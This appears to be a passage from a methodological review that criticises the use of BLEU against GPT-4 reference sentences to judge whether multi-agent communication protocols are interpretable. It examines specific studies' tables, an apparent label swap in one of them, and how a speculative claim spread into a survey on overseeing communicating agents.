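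An unrelated translation would probably still get a BLEU score well above zero, because the translation and the reference come from the same small set of formulaic sentences. The paper prints "Converging on prey location at (1,3)" and the same sentence with (3,3). If the coordinates count as one word, the BLEU score between the two is 0.76. A translation that names the wrong square can thus score far above the average in every task. In another experiment, only a quarter of the situations on a larger grid had GPT-4 sentences for training. The cosine similarity fell to 0.188, but BLEU was still 0.224, which may be close to the score for unrelated sentences from this set.

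Li and colleagues also tested prey locations that the agents had not met in training. With the prey at (1,1), BLEU is 0.41, but the example translation puts the prey at (1,0). With the prey at (1,3), BLEU is 0.27, and the example translation is correct. The scores probably average over many messages, so the examples may not be typical. But a program has the prey's true location and could check the coordinates in every translation. The share of correct squares would measure adequacy better than BLEU here, and it would be very easy to compute.

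The section reporting these scores is titled "Human interpretability", but no people took part. The scores measure how closely the agents imitate GPT-4, which is what training rewarded them for. A high score is still useful if GPT-4's messages are clear and true, because each vector then has an English sentence near it. But it would not show whether the agents also use the vector for something GPT-4 never mentioned.

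The best evidence in this study is a test of use. Li and colleagues put two trained agents in a team with one GPT-4 agent, which had to rely on the translations. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, so lower is better:

| Agents working with GPT-4 | Predators, some vision | Predators, own square only | Bomb team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-4's sentences | 8.5 | 15.5 | 23.2 |
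| With a code not linked to English | 10.3 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Without communication | 10.6 | 20.0 | 32.4 |

The second row is the important comparison because those agents coordinate well but their messages are useless to GPT-4. Each average comes from 24 games. Based on the reported standard deviations, the agents trained on language are ahead by 1.0 and 1.5 standard errors in the two predator games and behind by 1.0 in the bomb game. The translations may have helped GPT-4, but these results are too noisy to establish that. A cleaner test would keep the same agents and swap in translations from other situations.

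### A newer system with the same references

Few newer projects report a translation score. In much recent work, language models exchange internal vectors directly, and *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) notes that researchers judge these methods mainly by performance on the final task. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, compares 18 such methods and notes that people need extra tools to interpret the vectors. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) extracts patterns from messages in codes that agents develop themselves, and says that interpreting such messages has been little studied.

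Du and colleagues do report scores. Their agents send short discrete messages instead of long vectors, and the researchers evaluate them as Li and colleagues did, against sentences from a language model. They present their system as slightly better on every task, but the comparison has a problem:

| BLEU | New system | Li and colleagues' system, as the new paper reports it | The same, in the original paper |
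|---|---|---|---|
| Predators, own square only | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Predators, some vision | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Bomb team | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The older system's two predator scores are swapped, along with their error margins. Du and colleagues probably switched the labels when they copied the figures. If the original labels are right, the new system's lead in the game with some vision shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02, and its score there has an error margin of ±0.10. Its lead in the other predator game grows from 0.13 to 0.20.

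The reference sentences may have changed as well. A sentence about a position reads "moving down from (0, 3)" in the original paper and "moving right from (B, 3)" in the newer one. BLEU scores computed against different reference sentences would not be comparable, even with the right labels.

The 0.65 also equals the score of a variant that Du and colleagues use only as a comparison, in which the weights of the training goals stay fixed. The version they recommend adjusts one weight during training. It scores lower, at 0.62, but finishes the game in 8.7 steps instead of 9.6. Quoting the best BLEU score together with the best speed would therefore combine results from two different systems.

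### How a score turns into a claim about protocols

Levy and colleagues speculate that the inter-category game has a high BLEU score because having to tell categories apart makes the messages more like natural language and therefore easier to translate. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), which discusses how people could keep track of communicating agents, presents the same idea without calling it speculation. It says that protocols from such games tend to align more closely with natural language, which improves translation.

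The evidence for it is a difference in BLEU that does not appear in BERTScore. An overseer who chose the agents' training task on this basis might get English that looks more like captions, but would not know whether it conveys more of what the agents tell each other.
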